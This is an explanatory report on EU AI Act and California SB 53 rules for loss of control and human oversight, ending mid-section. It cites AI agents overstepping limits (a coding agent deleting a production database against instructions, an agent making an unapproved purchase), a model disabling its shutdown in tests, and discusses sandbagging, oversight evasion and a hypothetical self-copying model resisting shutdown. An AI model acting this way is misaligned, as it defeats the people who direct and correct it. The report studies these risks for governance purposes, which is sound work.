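# Loss-of-control rules for frontier AI models and human oversight duties for deployers

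## What the two kinds of rule are and whom they bind

Lawmakers have written two kinds of rule to keep artificial intelligence under human control. Human oversight duties apply to AI systems in sensitive uses such as hiring, lending and surgery. Whoever makes such a system must build it so that people can monitor, override and stop it, and an organisation that uses it must assign people to do so. Loss-of-control rules require developers of the most capable AI models to assess, limit and report the risk that humans will become unable to direct a model or shut it down. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024 and amended in July 2026, contains both kinds. SB 53, a 2025 California statute, contains loss-of-control rules but no oversight duties for users.

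### Three companies and one hiring tool

Suppose a retailer in France rents software that ranks job applications. A German firm sells the software under its own brand and pays a developer in California for access to the language model inside it.

Under *Article 3* of the AI Act, as published by the European Commission, the retailer is a "deployer": an organisation "using an AI system under its authority" for professional purposes. The German firm is the system's "provider", because it developed the system and markets it under its own name. The Californian developer is also a provider, but of a general-purpose AI model, one that can perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that other firms can build into many products. Being based in California does not exempt it, because Article 2 covers providers that place models on the EU market wherever their offices are (see the text with the 2026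 amendments in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

A model is the trained network alone, which takes in text or images and returns an output. A system is what people use, in this case the model plus an interface, standing instructions, a connection to the retailer's files and any tools that act on the model's output. One model can be part of thousands of systems, and the EU rules for models apply separately from those for systems.

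An AI system is high-risk, and so subject to strict requirements under the Act, if its intended use is on a list (Annex III) or if it is part of a product that EU law already regulates (Annex I). The European Commission's *AI Act* page, a public guide to the law, gives examples that include CV-sorting software, exam scoring, credit scoring and AI in robot-assisted surgery. Because the classification depends on use rather than capability, a small program trained on a few thousand old CVs can be high-risk, and even the most capable model is not high-risk until somebody gives it a listed use.

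So the German firm has to design the tool for human oversight, and the retailer has to staff that oversight. The Californian developer has neither duty, but it must document technical information about its model, partly for firms that build on it, as the European Commission explained in *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024). If the model is capable enough to carry "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale harm specific to the most capable models, the developer must also assess and reduce that risk, which includes loss of control. SB 53 can add duties for the developer, but not for the German firm or the retailer.

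A company can be both provider and deployer. If the retailer's own engineers build the ranking tool on the Californian model, and the retailer starts using it under its own name, the retailer is both, since Article 3 counts supply "for own use" as putting a system into service. Feeding CVs into an ordinary chatbot may also make a company both, because under Article 25 a company that gives a general-purpose system a high-risk purpose becomes its provider. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the amending regulation of July 2026, obliges the chatbot's original provider to give the company documentation, information on known failure modes and access for testing. The obligation does not apply if the original provider has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one, so chatbot companies have an obvious reason to include that restriction in their terms.

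### The thresholds

Both laws pick out the most capable models mainly by training compute, the number of arithmetical operations used to train a model. EU law presumes that a general-purpose model has systemic risk if its training compute exceeds 10^25 operations, as the European Commission (2025) restated in its guidelines for model providers. The presumption stands in for a vaguer test of "high-impact capabilities", which Article 3 defines as those that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI models". Read literally, that test gets harder to meet with every new release, while the compute threshold stays the same until the Commission amends it.

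The Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk even if it falls below the EU figure. A provider whose model is above the figure can contest the classification by showing, based on the model's capabilities, that it poses no systemic risk (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*, 2025).

California's compute threshold is firmer and ten times higher. Under the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), a frontier developer is one that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning. A "large" frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the state, but only large ones must write and publish a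 framework for managing catastrophic risk.

Ten thousand processors that each sustain 10^15 operations a second would pass the EU threshold in under twelve days and the Californian one in about 116. A developer that stops training between the two thresholds and sells the model in Europe has systemic-risk duties there but none under SB 53. A start-up that passes 10^26 operations using investors' money, with almost no sales, is a frontier developer under SB 53 but not a large one. SB 53 applies to developers that train a model, whereas an EU provider is someone who places one on the market. This difference matters when a developer keeps a model for its own use.

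### What losing control can mean

The thresholds determine which developers the model rules bind, but what those developers must guard against is less settled. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, describe two cases that involve AI agents, systems that pursue a goal over many steps by using tools. A coding agent wiped an entire production database after its user had told it to change nothing. OpenAI's agent Operator bought a product when its user had asked only for the cheapest option, although OpenAI had trained it to ask before any purchase. People use "loss of control" both for failures like these, which were easy to stop, and for a model that nobody can ever stop.

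The leading definitions fall at different points on that range. The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary code from July 2025 that model providers can use to show compliance, covers risks from humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The International AI Safety Report, an expert review chaired by Yoshua Bengio, reserves "loss of control" for systems that "operate outside of anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining control". The wiped database fits the Code's definition but not the Report's, since the user plainly could not direct the agent reliably, which is enough only under the Code.

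Stix and colleagues tried to bring order to this by pricing the outcomes. They went through 130 works, found 40 loss-of-control scenarios and kept the 12 that were concrete enough for an estimate of economic damage. From these they derived three degrees:

- **Deviation** is limited harm that people can contain easily, below about $1.4 billion. Both agent cases belong here.
- **Bounded loss of control** is great damage that people can contain only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. Eight of the 12 scenarios fall here.
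- **Strict loss of control** is permanent and total, as in human extinction. The other four scenarios fall here.

The $1.4 billion threshold comes from the US Department of Homeland Security, which in 2011 treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it caused at least $1 billion in losses. Stix and colleagues adjusted that figure for inflation. They argue that only the Bounded and Strict degrees should count as "loss of control", and that the Code should be read that way. Under the Code, a systemic risk must have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale, and the loss of one database meets neither condition.

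That legal argument is good, but their argument from the literature is weaker. The cheapest of the 12 scenarios costs $30 billion, about twenty times the boundary, so the scenarios do little to show where the boundary belongs, and people who write about AI catastrophes were likely to pick expensive ones anyway. Stix and colleagues also used the same dollar estimate for a scenario's severity and for its persistence (how hard it is to interrupt), so their two-axis graph shows only one measurement. And some legislators do want the wide reading. The definition in a US Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal includes a system that "behaves contrary to its instruction", and Stix and colleagues used that definition as one of four filters for their scenarios.

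Damage is an awkward measure for rules about risk. A model that disables its own shutdown command during a laboratory test causes no damage, so by that measure the event is at most a Deviation. Yet it is some of the most relevant evidence a developer could have when assessing the risk of losing control. Stix and colleagues allow for this when they write that some contained Deviations may be "canaries in the coal mine".

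Control engineers start from causes instead. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere et al., 2025) borrows a method from safety-critical industries that treats any system as a loop. A controller sends commands to a process, receives information back, and must keep the process within set limits, called "safety constraints". Once the process runs outside them, the controller has lost control, however much or little damage results. By this definition, the coding agent's user lost control in the full sense if "change nothing in the database" was a safety constraint.

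The method examines how this happens. A controller can fail to give a necessary command, give a harmful one, give one at the wrong time, or keep one up for the wrong length of time. Control can fail even when every component works as designed. It often weakens before it fails. Staff grow complacent because nothing has gone wrong, their understanding of the system becomes outdated, and eventually a trigger exposes several weaknesses at once.

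A recruiter at the French retailer might read every rejected application in January but approve the ranking unread by June. The model has not resisted anyone and nobody has lost a billion dollars, so the case does not register on Apollo Research's scale. On the engineers' view, the retailer's control is already degrading, and the retailer should fix this within its own organisation, for instance through regular audits. Oversight duties target roughly this sort of failure, while the model rules target the large events in the scenarios. The engineering approach has had little testing on AI so far. Barrett and colleagues developed it for one simple arrangement, in which human operators are in charge of a process that contains an AI, and tried it on an invented case of an intelligence agency that monitors chats. They leave open whether it would work for a superintelligent system.

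### The calendar

The rules for model developers took effect before the oversight duties, and in 2026 EU legislators widened the gap.

| Date | What starts | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | EU bans on certain practices; AI literacy duty | Providers and deployers |
| 2 August 2025 | EU duties for general-purpose models | Model providers |
| 1 January 2026 | SB 53 | Frontier developers |
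| 2 August 2026 | Commission's power to enforce the EU model duties | Model providers |
| 2 December 2027 | EU high-risk duties for listed uses, such as hiring | System providers and deployers |
| 2 August 2028 | EU high-risk duties for AI in regulated products | System providers and deployers |

The governor signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect three months later. He had vetoed an earlier, stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025).

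In the EU, the duties for listed high-risk uses were due to start on 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July, delayed them by sixteen months and the duties for regulated products by a year. The EU explained in recital 40 that technical standards and guidance were late and that member states were behind in setting up supervisory authorities. The Omnibus did not change the starting date for the model duties, though models on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

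As of December 2026, the Californian developer in the example has duties that the Commission can enforce. Under the Act, the German firm does not yet have to design its tool for human oversight, and the retailer does not yet have to assign anyone to oversee it. Data protection and anti-discrimination law still apply to the retailer, as does the AI literacy duty. The Omnibus softened that duty, so a company must take measures to support its staff's understanding of AI but need not guarantee any particular level of it.

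The oversight duties may apply to this tool late or never. Under the amended Article 111, the Act's requirements apply to operators, including deployers, of a high-risk system already on the market before the starting date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. If one unit was sold before that date, the exemption also covers later units of the same type. Systems intended for public authorities are an exception and must comply by 2 August 2030. Recital 177 equates a significant change with a "substantial modification", which Article 3 defines as a change that the provider did not plan for in its initial conformity assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its purpose. An older system may never have had such an assessment, so if the German firm replaced the language model inside its tool in 2028, it is unclear what a regulator would compare the changed tool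 with.

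## Human oversight of high-risk systems in the EU AI Act

Under Article 14 of the AI Act, the provider, which makes the high-risk system, decides most of what human oversight will involve. Under Article 26, the deployer, which uses the system, supplies the people. The Digital Omnibus postponed these duties but did not change the wording of either article. The consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14* marks no amendments, nor does Osborne Clarke's marked-up version of Article 26.

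A bank illustrates the duties better than the French retailer because the Act adds a duty for credit scoring that most employers don't have, and relaxes others for financial institutions. Suppose a software firm develops a system that scores applicants for consumer loans, and sells it under its own name. The firm is the provider, and a bank that uses the system is the deployer. One of the bank's loan officers looks at each score and decides whether to lend. Suppose also that the system reaches the market after 2 December 2027, when the duties for credit scoring start, so the exemption for older systems doesn't apply.

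The loan officer's involvement does not make the system any less high-risk. Article 6 has an exception for listed systems that pose no significant risk, for instance because they only perform a preparatory task, but it never covers a system that profiles people. Scoring someone's creditworthiness from personal data is profiling, so the exception does not apply even if a human merely consults the score. In its draft guidelines of May 2026, the Commission wrote more generally that human involvement "has no effect on the classification of the system as high-risk", as quoted in Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026).

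### What the provider builds and what it writes down

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. For a credit-scoring system, the main risk is unfair discrimination. Providers have to consider foreseeable misuse as well as the intended purpose. For example, if loan officers are likely to use a consumer-loan score for a shopkeeper's business loan, the oversight measures should address that use.

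Article 14 allows the firm to build an oversight measure into the system, "when technically feasible", or to identify a measure for the bank to carry out. For example, the software could hold back each rejection until the loan officer has opened the applicant's file, or the firm could instruct the bank to have a second officer recheck one rejection in twenty. The firm can use either kind of measure or both, as long as they are in proportion to the risks, the system's autonomy and the context of use.

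Article 9, on risk management, makes it hard for the firm to leave everything to the customer. The firm must first eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as is technically feasible. It must then add controls for the risks it cannot eliminate, and give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. It must also consider what knowledge and experience it can expect of the system's users, so it cannot design a system for a bank's branch staff as if they were statisticians.

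The firm also writes the instructions for use. Under Article 13, these must include the system's intended purpose, the accuracy the firm measured in testing, the known circumstances that could create risks, and the oversight measures. Where appropriate, they must also include how well the system performs for particular groups of people. Useful entries for the bank would include the share of reliable borrowers whom the system wrongly marks as likely to default, and whether that share is higher among applicants under 25.

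### What the loan officer must be able to do

The provider must supply the bank with a system that gives the overseer five abilities, "as appropriate and proportionate". The Act does not prescribe particular features, so the examples on the right are only illustrations.

| Ability under Article 14(4) | How the firm might provide it |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | A warning appears when an applicant is self-employed, because the firm tested the system mostly on salaried people |
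| Remain aware of automation bias | The loan officer must enter a provisional view before the score appears |
| Interpret the output correctly | The screen shows the score of 540, the bank's cut-off of 600 and the factors that lowered the score most |
| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | The loan officer can lend despite a low score, and the bank can reopen an old rejection |
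| Intervene in the system's operation or stop it | A control halts scoring in a safe state |

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output without checking it. Article 14 requires only that the overseer be able "to remain aware of the possible tendency". A loan officer who clicks through a notice about automation bias every morning and then accepts every score has arguably remained aware of it. The article's first paragraph can be read to require more, since people can hardly "effectively" oversee a system if they never catch its errors. No authority or court can have tested that reading yet, because the duty has not taken effect.

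The Act places this duty on the provider, and the bank, as a deployer, has oversight duties only under Article 26. *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, from the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), mistakenly describes the provider's duty as something deployers need to ensure.

Article 14 does not require anyone to look at each credit score before the bank acts on it. By contrast, a deployer of remote biometric identification, such as a camera system that matches faces in a crowd, may act on a match only after two competent people have separately verified it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum. For loans, data protection law comes closer to requiring human review, because it restricts purely automated decisions. In the 2023 *SCHUFA* case, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit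 score can itself be such a decision if the lender draws strongly on it. Cornelia Kutterer, a researcher at the Université Grenoble Alpes, told IAPP that organisations planning their oversight can take cues from data protection law.

### What the bank must do

The European Commission's *Article 26* lists duties for deployers of high-risk systems, such as a bank, but deployers often assume that complying with the Act is the vendor's job. In IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, a practitioner who helps companies prepare for the Act includes this assumption among the five most common gaps.

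A bank that uses a high-risk system to score loan applications must take measures to ensure that its staff follow the system's instructions. Those instructions are written by a private firm, but they become legally binding on the firm's customers. If they tell loan officers to review in full every application that scores within 20 points of the cut-off, a bank that skips those reviews breaches the Act. If the instructions are vague, so is the bank's duty. The bank may organise its staff as it likes to carry out the measures. It must also ensure that the input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative, so using income figures from several years ago could be a breach even if the software works perfectly.

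The people who oversee the system must have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Authority is probably the hardest for a bank to provide. The override button is of little use if a manager questions every loan an officer grants against the score, or if a default counts against the officer only when the officer overruled the system. Support presumably includes enough time, which an officer with ninety seconds per file does not have. The Act sets no figures for caseloads or hours of training, but this duty is firmer than the softened duty on AI literacy because Article 26 still requires the competence needed for oversight.

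Deployers must monitor a high-risk system on the basis of its instructions. A bank meets this duty by complying with the internal governance rules in EU financial services law. This provision mentions only "the monitoring obligation", so on a plain reading the duty to suspend use still applies to banks.

The bank must suspend use when it has reason to consider that using the system according to the instructions may create a risk as defined in Article 79. That definition borrows from product safety law and covers, roughly, potential harm to health, safety or fundamental rights beyond what is acceptable for the intended use. If a bank analyst finds that the system rejects applicants from two immigrant neighbourhoods three times as often as people with similar finances elsewhere, the bank must stop using it and inform, without undue delay, the market surveillance authority and either the firm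 or its distributor. The bank does not need proof of discrimination, because "reason to consider" and "may" set a low threshold. Loan officers would return to assessing files by hand or with an older method. Article 26 does not state what evidence would allow the bank to resume use.

This legal duty to suspend falls on the bank, not on individual loan officers. An officer would also be unlikely to spot the pattern, because it shows up only across thousands of files. A bank that relies on its loan officers alone for oversight will therefore miss some of the problems that should trigger a suspension. When suspension means lending less, the bank also has an incentive to look less carefully, since it will then find fewer reasons to suspend. If the analyst's finding amounts to a serious incident, reporting duties apply as well.

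The bank must also keep the logs that the system generates automatically, if it controls them, for a period suited to the system's purpose and for at least six months. Many loans that go bad do so after six months, so the suitable period for credit may well be longer. The content of the logs is a bigger problem. Article 12 requires a record of who checked the result for remote biometric identification, but has no equivalent for credit scoring. The bank could meet the minimum with logs that omit whether the loan officer followed the score. Nobody could then calculate how often officers disagree with the system, and a rate near zero would be the simplest sign that they have stopped reading the files.

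The bank must also tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system to decide, or help decide, on their loans. An employer must inform affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system in the workplace. This duty would apply to the retailer if its hiring tool also ranked existing staff for promotion.

### The rights assessment and the fines

A bank that uses an AI system for credit scoring must assess the system's effects on fundamental rights before first using it. *Article 27* of the Act imposes this duty on public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and deployers of systems for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. *Recital 96* gives banks and insurers as examples. A retailer that uses an AI hiring tool does not have this duty.

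The assessment has six parts. The bank describes the process in which it will use the system, for how long and how often it will use it, and which groups of people the system is likely to affect. It also sets out the specific risks of harm to those groups, how it will carry out human oversight according to the instructions, and what it will do if a risk materialises, including how people can complain. It must send the results to the market surveillance authority on a template from the AI Office, the Commission body that also supervises general-purpose models. It must update the assessment if anything in it changes.

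The bank does not have to wait for the authority to approve the results. In similar cases, it may rely on an assessment the provider has already made. The Omnibus added the option to cross-refer to the data protection impact assessment the bank has to write anyway, or to include parts of it. This saves duplicate work, but it also means a bank could assemble most of the document from existing text without anybody asking whether its loan officers can do what the document describes.

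*Chapter XII* on artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces the amended penalty rules, including the maximum fines. A deployer that breaches Article 26 faces up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The same ceiling applies to a provider that breaches its general obligations under Article 16, which include designing for oversight. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two figures, and the Omnibus extended this rule to somewhat larger firms called "small mid-caps". For the same failure of oversight, the bank could be fined up to €60 million if its turnover is €2 billion, while the software firm that designed the oversight measures could be fined up to €600,000 if it is a small company with a turnover of €20 million.

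Article 27 is not on the list of breaches that carry these fines, so a bank that skips the rights assessment faces only the penalties that each member state sets under its general power to punish infringements of the Act.

### What the duties leave out

These requirements apply because the system is used for credit scoring, so the list of abilities the loan officer needs stays the same even if the firm switches to a far more capable model.

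The testing duties also depend on the system's intended use. Under Article 9, the firm must test whether the system performs consistently for its intended purpose and meets the Act's requirements, using measures it defined beforehand. Article 15 also requires resilience against errors, faults, and attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter the system's use, outputs or performance. No provision in this part of the Act expressly requires the firm or the bank to test whether the model itself tries to avoid oversight, for instance by behaving differently when it detects monitoring.

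The risk of a system evading oversight hardly matters for a conventional credit score, because a formula that turns twenty numbers into one cannot evade anyone. The risk would matter if the firm replaced the formula with an AI agent that collects documents, writes to the applicant and recommends a decision with reasons. The loan officer would then judge the agent largely by its own account of what it had done. Article 14 requires that overseers be able to detect "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance", but this helps only with anomalies they can see.

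A provider might still have to test for such behaviour under the general duty in Article 9 to identify the "known and the reasonably foreseeable risks". Once researchers have published evidence that a model evades monitoring, a firm that builds on that model can hardly call the risk unforeseeable. This argument is reasonable but limited, because Article 9 covers only risks that the firm can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. A small firm that rents a model from a large developer may be able to do little about the model's behaviour.

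### The standard and the guidelines

Providers can't tell exactly what words like "effectively" and "proportionate" require, and the EU relies on technical standards to fill in the detail. Once the EU cites a standard in its Official Journal, products that conform to it are presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements, as iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) explains in its entry on a companion standard for quality management. The oversight standard, prEN 18229-3, was still a draft in the autumn of 2026. DIN, the German standards body, published the draft as *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) on 7 August and took comments until 7 October.

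The draft is more detailed than the Act, with separate clauses for reviewing decisions afterwards, stepping in when an alert goes off, and monitoring continuously. At the bank, these might correspond to a monthly sample of old rejections, a full review whenever a score falls near the cut-off, and an analyst who watches approval rates. DIN's table of contents also lists clauses on how quickly a person must react, on overload, and on cases where nobody could technically intervene in real time. Two further clauses could change practice more. One sets conditions for measures that a provider leaves to deployers, which should make it harder for the provider to leave all oversight to the bank. The other covers "testing for automation bias", whereas the Act addresses only awareness of that bias.

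According to StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the standard is meant mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, so the bank will get less direct help from it than the firm will. To speed up work on AI, the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided to skip the formal vote on a draft if the public enquiry goes well, and to deal with the comments in the next version. If they treat the oversight draft this way, objections sent in by October 2026 will not alter the first edition.

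Official guidance is further behind. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) cover only which systems are high-risk, and leave the requirements for those systems and the duties of providers and deployers to later guidelines. The classification guidelines were due on 2 February 2026, but the Commission was still collecting comments on the draft until 23 June, with no date for a final version, according to IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*. Some national authorities have not waited. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has its own handbook on Article 14, the *Human oversight guideline*. It refers to the Act as published in 2024, which matters little because Article 14 has not changed.

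### Whether people can do the job

The main criticism of human oversight rules is that people are bad at overseeing automated systems. Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) surveys 41 policies that prescribe human oversight and compares them with research on how people work with algorithms. Green concludes that people cannot do what the policies expect, because they judge the quality of an algorithm's output poorly and so override it in the wrong cases. His more damaging conclusion is that oversight rules make faulty systems look safe, which helps agencies adopt them and lets agencies and vendors avoid blame for the harm.

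Green's argument about governments also applies to the bank. If the system is biased and the loan officer signs each rejection, the firm can blame the officer, and the officer can blame a score that nobody could fully explain. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, applies the criticism directly to Article 14 and argues that there is "no evidence that it actually works".

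Defenders of the Act can reply that it requires more than the presence of a human reviewer. The firm has to provide tools for interpreting the score and design with automation bias in mind, and the bank has to choose trained people and give them authority and support. These duties are a fair answer to the charge that the drafters were naive, but a weaker answer to the evidence, because the Act does not expressly require anyone to measure whether the training and warnings work. A bank could do so quite cheaply by slipping files with deliberately wrong scores into the loan officers' queue and counting how many they catch. If the officers caught only a quarter, the oversight would not be effective, even if they were trained. The clause on automation bias in the draft standard may lead to tests of this kind.

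Green would go further and require an agency to show evidence that its proposed form of oversight works before it adopts an algorithm. The agency would also have to submit that evidence for public review and approval. The Act's closest equivalent is the rights assessment, which only requires the bank to describe its oversight.

### California's human involvement test

California gives human involvement the opposite legal effect. Under the California Consumer Privacy Act, the California Privacy Protection Agency wrote rules on automated decisions that bind businesses using such technology. The rules took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the agency, and businesses that already use the technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the part on automated decisions.

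The California Privacy Protection Agency explained in its replies to public comments that the CCPA rules on automated decision-making technology (ADMT) cover technology that processes personal data and fully or substantially replaces human decision-making. A business takes on duties when it uses this technology for a significant decision. National Law Review's *California Finalizes New CCPA Rules on ADMT, Cybersecurity Audits, and Risk Assessments* (2025) lists lending, housing, employment, education and health care among the areas these decisions cover. The duties include generally letting consumers opt out.

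A technology "substantially replaces" human decisions if the business uses its output without human involvement. To count as involved, a reviewer must know how to interpret and use the output, actively analyse it together with other relevant information, and be able to change the decision, as two summaries in National Law Review describe. If a business meets these requirements, its tool falls outside the definition and the duties do not apply.

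A credit-scoring system is exempt from California's rules if a competent loan officer studies each file, whereas the EU rules require such an officer as part of compliance. California's test is stricter in one respect, because the reviewer must actually review, while Article 14 concerns what the overseer is able to do. A bank whose loan officers approve scores without reading them would fail California's test. Mondaq's *CCPA finalizes rules on implicit bias risks, cyber security audits* makes the same point about nominal human review. But the test does not protect against a diligent officer who trusts the score too much, nor does it require the software firm to design against that.

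An earlier version would have closed this gap. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *CPPA Draft Risk Assessment and Automated Decisionmaking Technology Regulations* also covered technology whose output is "a key factor in a human's decisionmaking", which describes most credit scores. The agency's board dropped that provision, and Morgan Lewis' *CPPA Board Finalizes New Rules on ADMT, Cybersecurity Audits, and Risk Assessments* (2025) summarizes the final rules as limited to decisions made without human involvement. Even the final rules may not matter much to a bank, because the California Consumer Privacy Act exempts personal information that the federal Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act already regulates, which includes much of what a bank collects from loan applicants.

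## Loss of control in the EU Code of Practice

A bank's oversight duties depend on what its system is for, whereas Article 55 of the AI Act applies to providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk whatever their customers do with the models. Article 55(1)(a) requires these providers to evaluate their models with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Under Article 55(1)(b), they must assess and mitigate systemic risks that may stem from developing a model, placing it on the market or using it. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (2026) lists serious-incident reporting and cybersecurity as further duties.

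The article does not mention loss of control and sets no test that a model must pass. Recital 110 mentions problems of control and models that copy themselves, but recitals only help interpret the law. Article 55(2) lets providers rely on a code of practice until technical standards supply the detail. The Commission appointed independent experts to write the code, and they spent nine months on its Safety and Security chapter, according to the chairs' statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

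The Code does not carry the presumption of conformity that comes with a harmonised standard (*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, 2026). Samwald, Bengio and colleagues acknowledge at the start of the chapter in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* that following the Code is not "conclusive evidence of compliance".

### Who signed

Signing the code is voluntary. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed all three chapters (transparency, copyright, and safety and security), including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. But the safety and security chapter matters only to the few providers whose models carry systemic risk, so it affects fewer companies than have signed it. The Italian telecoms company Fastweb, for example, is on the list but probably has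 no such model.

Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter and accused the rest of the Code of "overreach", TechInformed reported. xAI has to show in some other way that it meets the Act's duties on transparency and copyright. Meta refused to sign any of the Code. Its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, wrote that the Code contains "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to TechRepublic's *Europe's New AI Rulebook*. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list of signatories either.

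A company that refuses to sign the Code must still comply with Article 55. If Meta places a model with systemic risk on the EU market, it must demonstrate compliance "through other means", according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Its approach may still have to stay close to the Code, because the Commission also draws on the Code when it assesses those other means, as GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* points out. Signatories get more legal certainty, and Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that they could also expect less scrutiny and smaller fines.

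### The definition and the sources of risk

Appendix 1.4 of the chapter names four risks that every signatory must assess for each model with systemic risk. One is loss of control, defined as "risks from humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify ...". The other three are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Signatories may conclude that any of these four risks is low, but only after assessing them. They must also search for other systemic risks, though they may find none.

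As with the wiped database, losing one of the three abilities is enough to count as loss of control. The definition's second sentence lists possible sources of the risk, including deception, self-replication, power-seeking and resistance to changes in the model's goals. The glossary's definition of deception includes detecting an evaluation and deliberately underperforming.

Appendix 1.3 has a longer list of possible sources, which serves all four risks. Samwald and colleagues sort them into 14 capabilities, 10 propensities and 13 "affordances" and other conditions in which people use the model. Many of them bear on loss of control:

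| Kind of source | Examples that bear on loss of control |
|---|---|
| Capabilities (what the model is able to do) | Operating autonomously; planning far ahead; knowing when it is under evaluation; evading human oversight; replicating itself; automating AI research |
| Propensities (what the model tends to do) | Misalignment with human intent; harmful resistance to goal changes; power-seeking; colluding with other AI systems |
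| Conditions of use | Access to tools and computing power; level of human oversight; weak infrastructure security; number of users |

Human oversight is on the list twice, once as something a model may be able to evade and once as a condition of use. Oversight is a duty for the bank and, for the model's provider, one of the factors that raise or lower the risk. If most customers approve the model's output unread, as the French recruiter did with the ranking in June, the provider should estimate a higher risk. The provider cannot assume ideal users, because under the chapter its assessment should cover reasonably foreseeable software and system designs around the model. But the chapter gives the provider no authority over how many people a customer assigns to watch the model.

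### From scenario to estimate

Suppose the Californian developer has signed the Code and has trained its first model above the EU threshold, one that can run a software project for days on its own. It notifies the Commission on 4 January 2027 and plans to release the model on 1 March. Before release, it needs a Safety and Security Framework, a standing document on how it manages systemic risk. The Code requires the company to approve the Framework within four weeks of the notification and at least two weeks before release, so the deadline is 1 February. The company must then give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approval. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has published a sample framework for a hypothetical developer. The sample, *Safety Security Framework* (2025), covers models that a company develops, sells or uses.

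The developer starts by writing a scenario. For example, a customer lets the model maintain its servers overnight, and an engineer then orders the model to stop. The model has already started copies of itself on other machines, so the engineer shuts down one copy while the rest keep working. At this stage the evidence comes mostly from outside the company: published research, incident databases, expert interviews, and near misses involving similar models. A scenario that affects only one customer is too small to count as systemic, so the developer also has to consider how the same behaviour could spread across thousands of customers using the model.

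The team could then evaluate the model in a replica of a customer's network, with the tools that customers would give it, and interrupt it in the middle of a task. The testers tell the model to copy itself in some runs, to measure whether it can, and do not mention copying in others, to measure whether it tends to. The Code requires methods that minimise the risk of a model hiding its abilities. It also requires that testers have access, as appropriate, to the model's written reasoning and to a version with the fewest safeguards. It considers 20 business days enough for most evaluations. The tests must also be a good guide to behaviour outside the laboratory, which a provider might show by documenting how the test environment differs from real use.

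Suppose a model never copies itself unprompted in 500 test runs. If the true rate were *p*, the chance of 500 clean runs would be (1 − *p*)^500, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.6%. The result therefore rules out only rates above about 0.6%, at 95% confidence. This assumes that the model behaves in the test as it would when a customer uses it, but a model that recognises the test may behave differently.

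Outside evaluators must also test the model, and they must be financially and operationally independent of the developer. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes an AI Office workshop on what else should qualify them. The developer can do without them if it searches early and finds nobody qualified, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty. It can also do without them if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one, which mainly requires that it score no higher on relevant benchmarks. A model that was on the market before the Code appeared can serve as the earlier one even if it never went through this process, provided there are no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. The developer can't use this exemption here because its new model is more capable than any it has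 sold.

The developer then estimates how likely the harm is and how severe it would be. In an invented example, customers order the model to stop 100,000 times a year, and in one case in ten it has login details for other machines. It copies itself in at most 0.6% of those cases, and the monitoring software misses one attempt in twenty. If these factors are independent, the upper estimate is 100,000 × 0.1 × 0.006 × 0.05, or three escaped copies a year. A model with 500 clean runs could therefore still escape several times a year once enough people use it.

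The Code does not require a calculation like that. Providers may also give their estimate as a single word, such as "moderate", or as a cell in a matrix, so two providers with identical test results could submit estimates that nobody can compare.

### The decision to release

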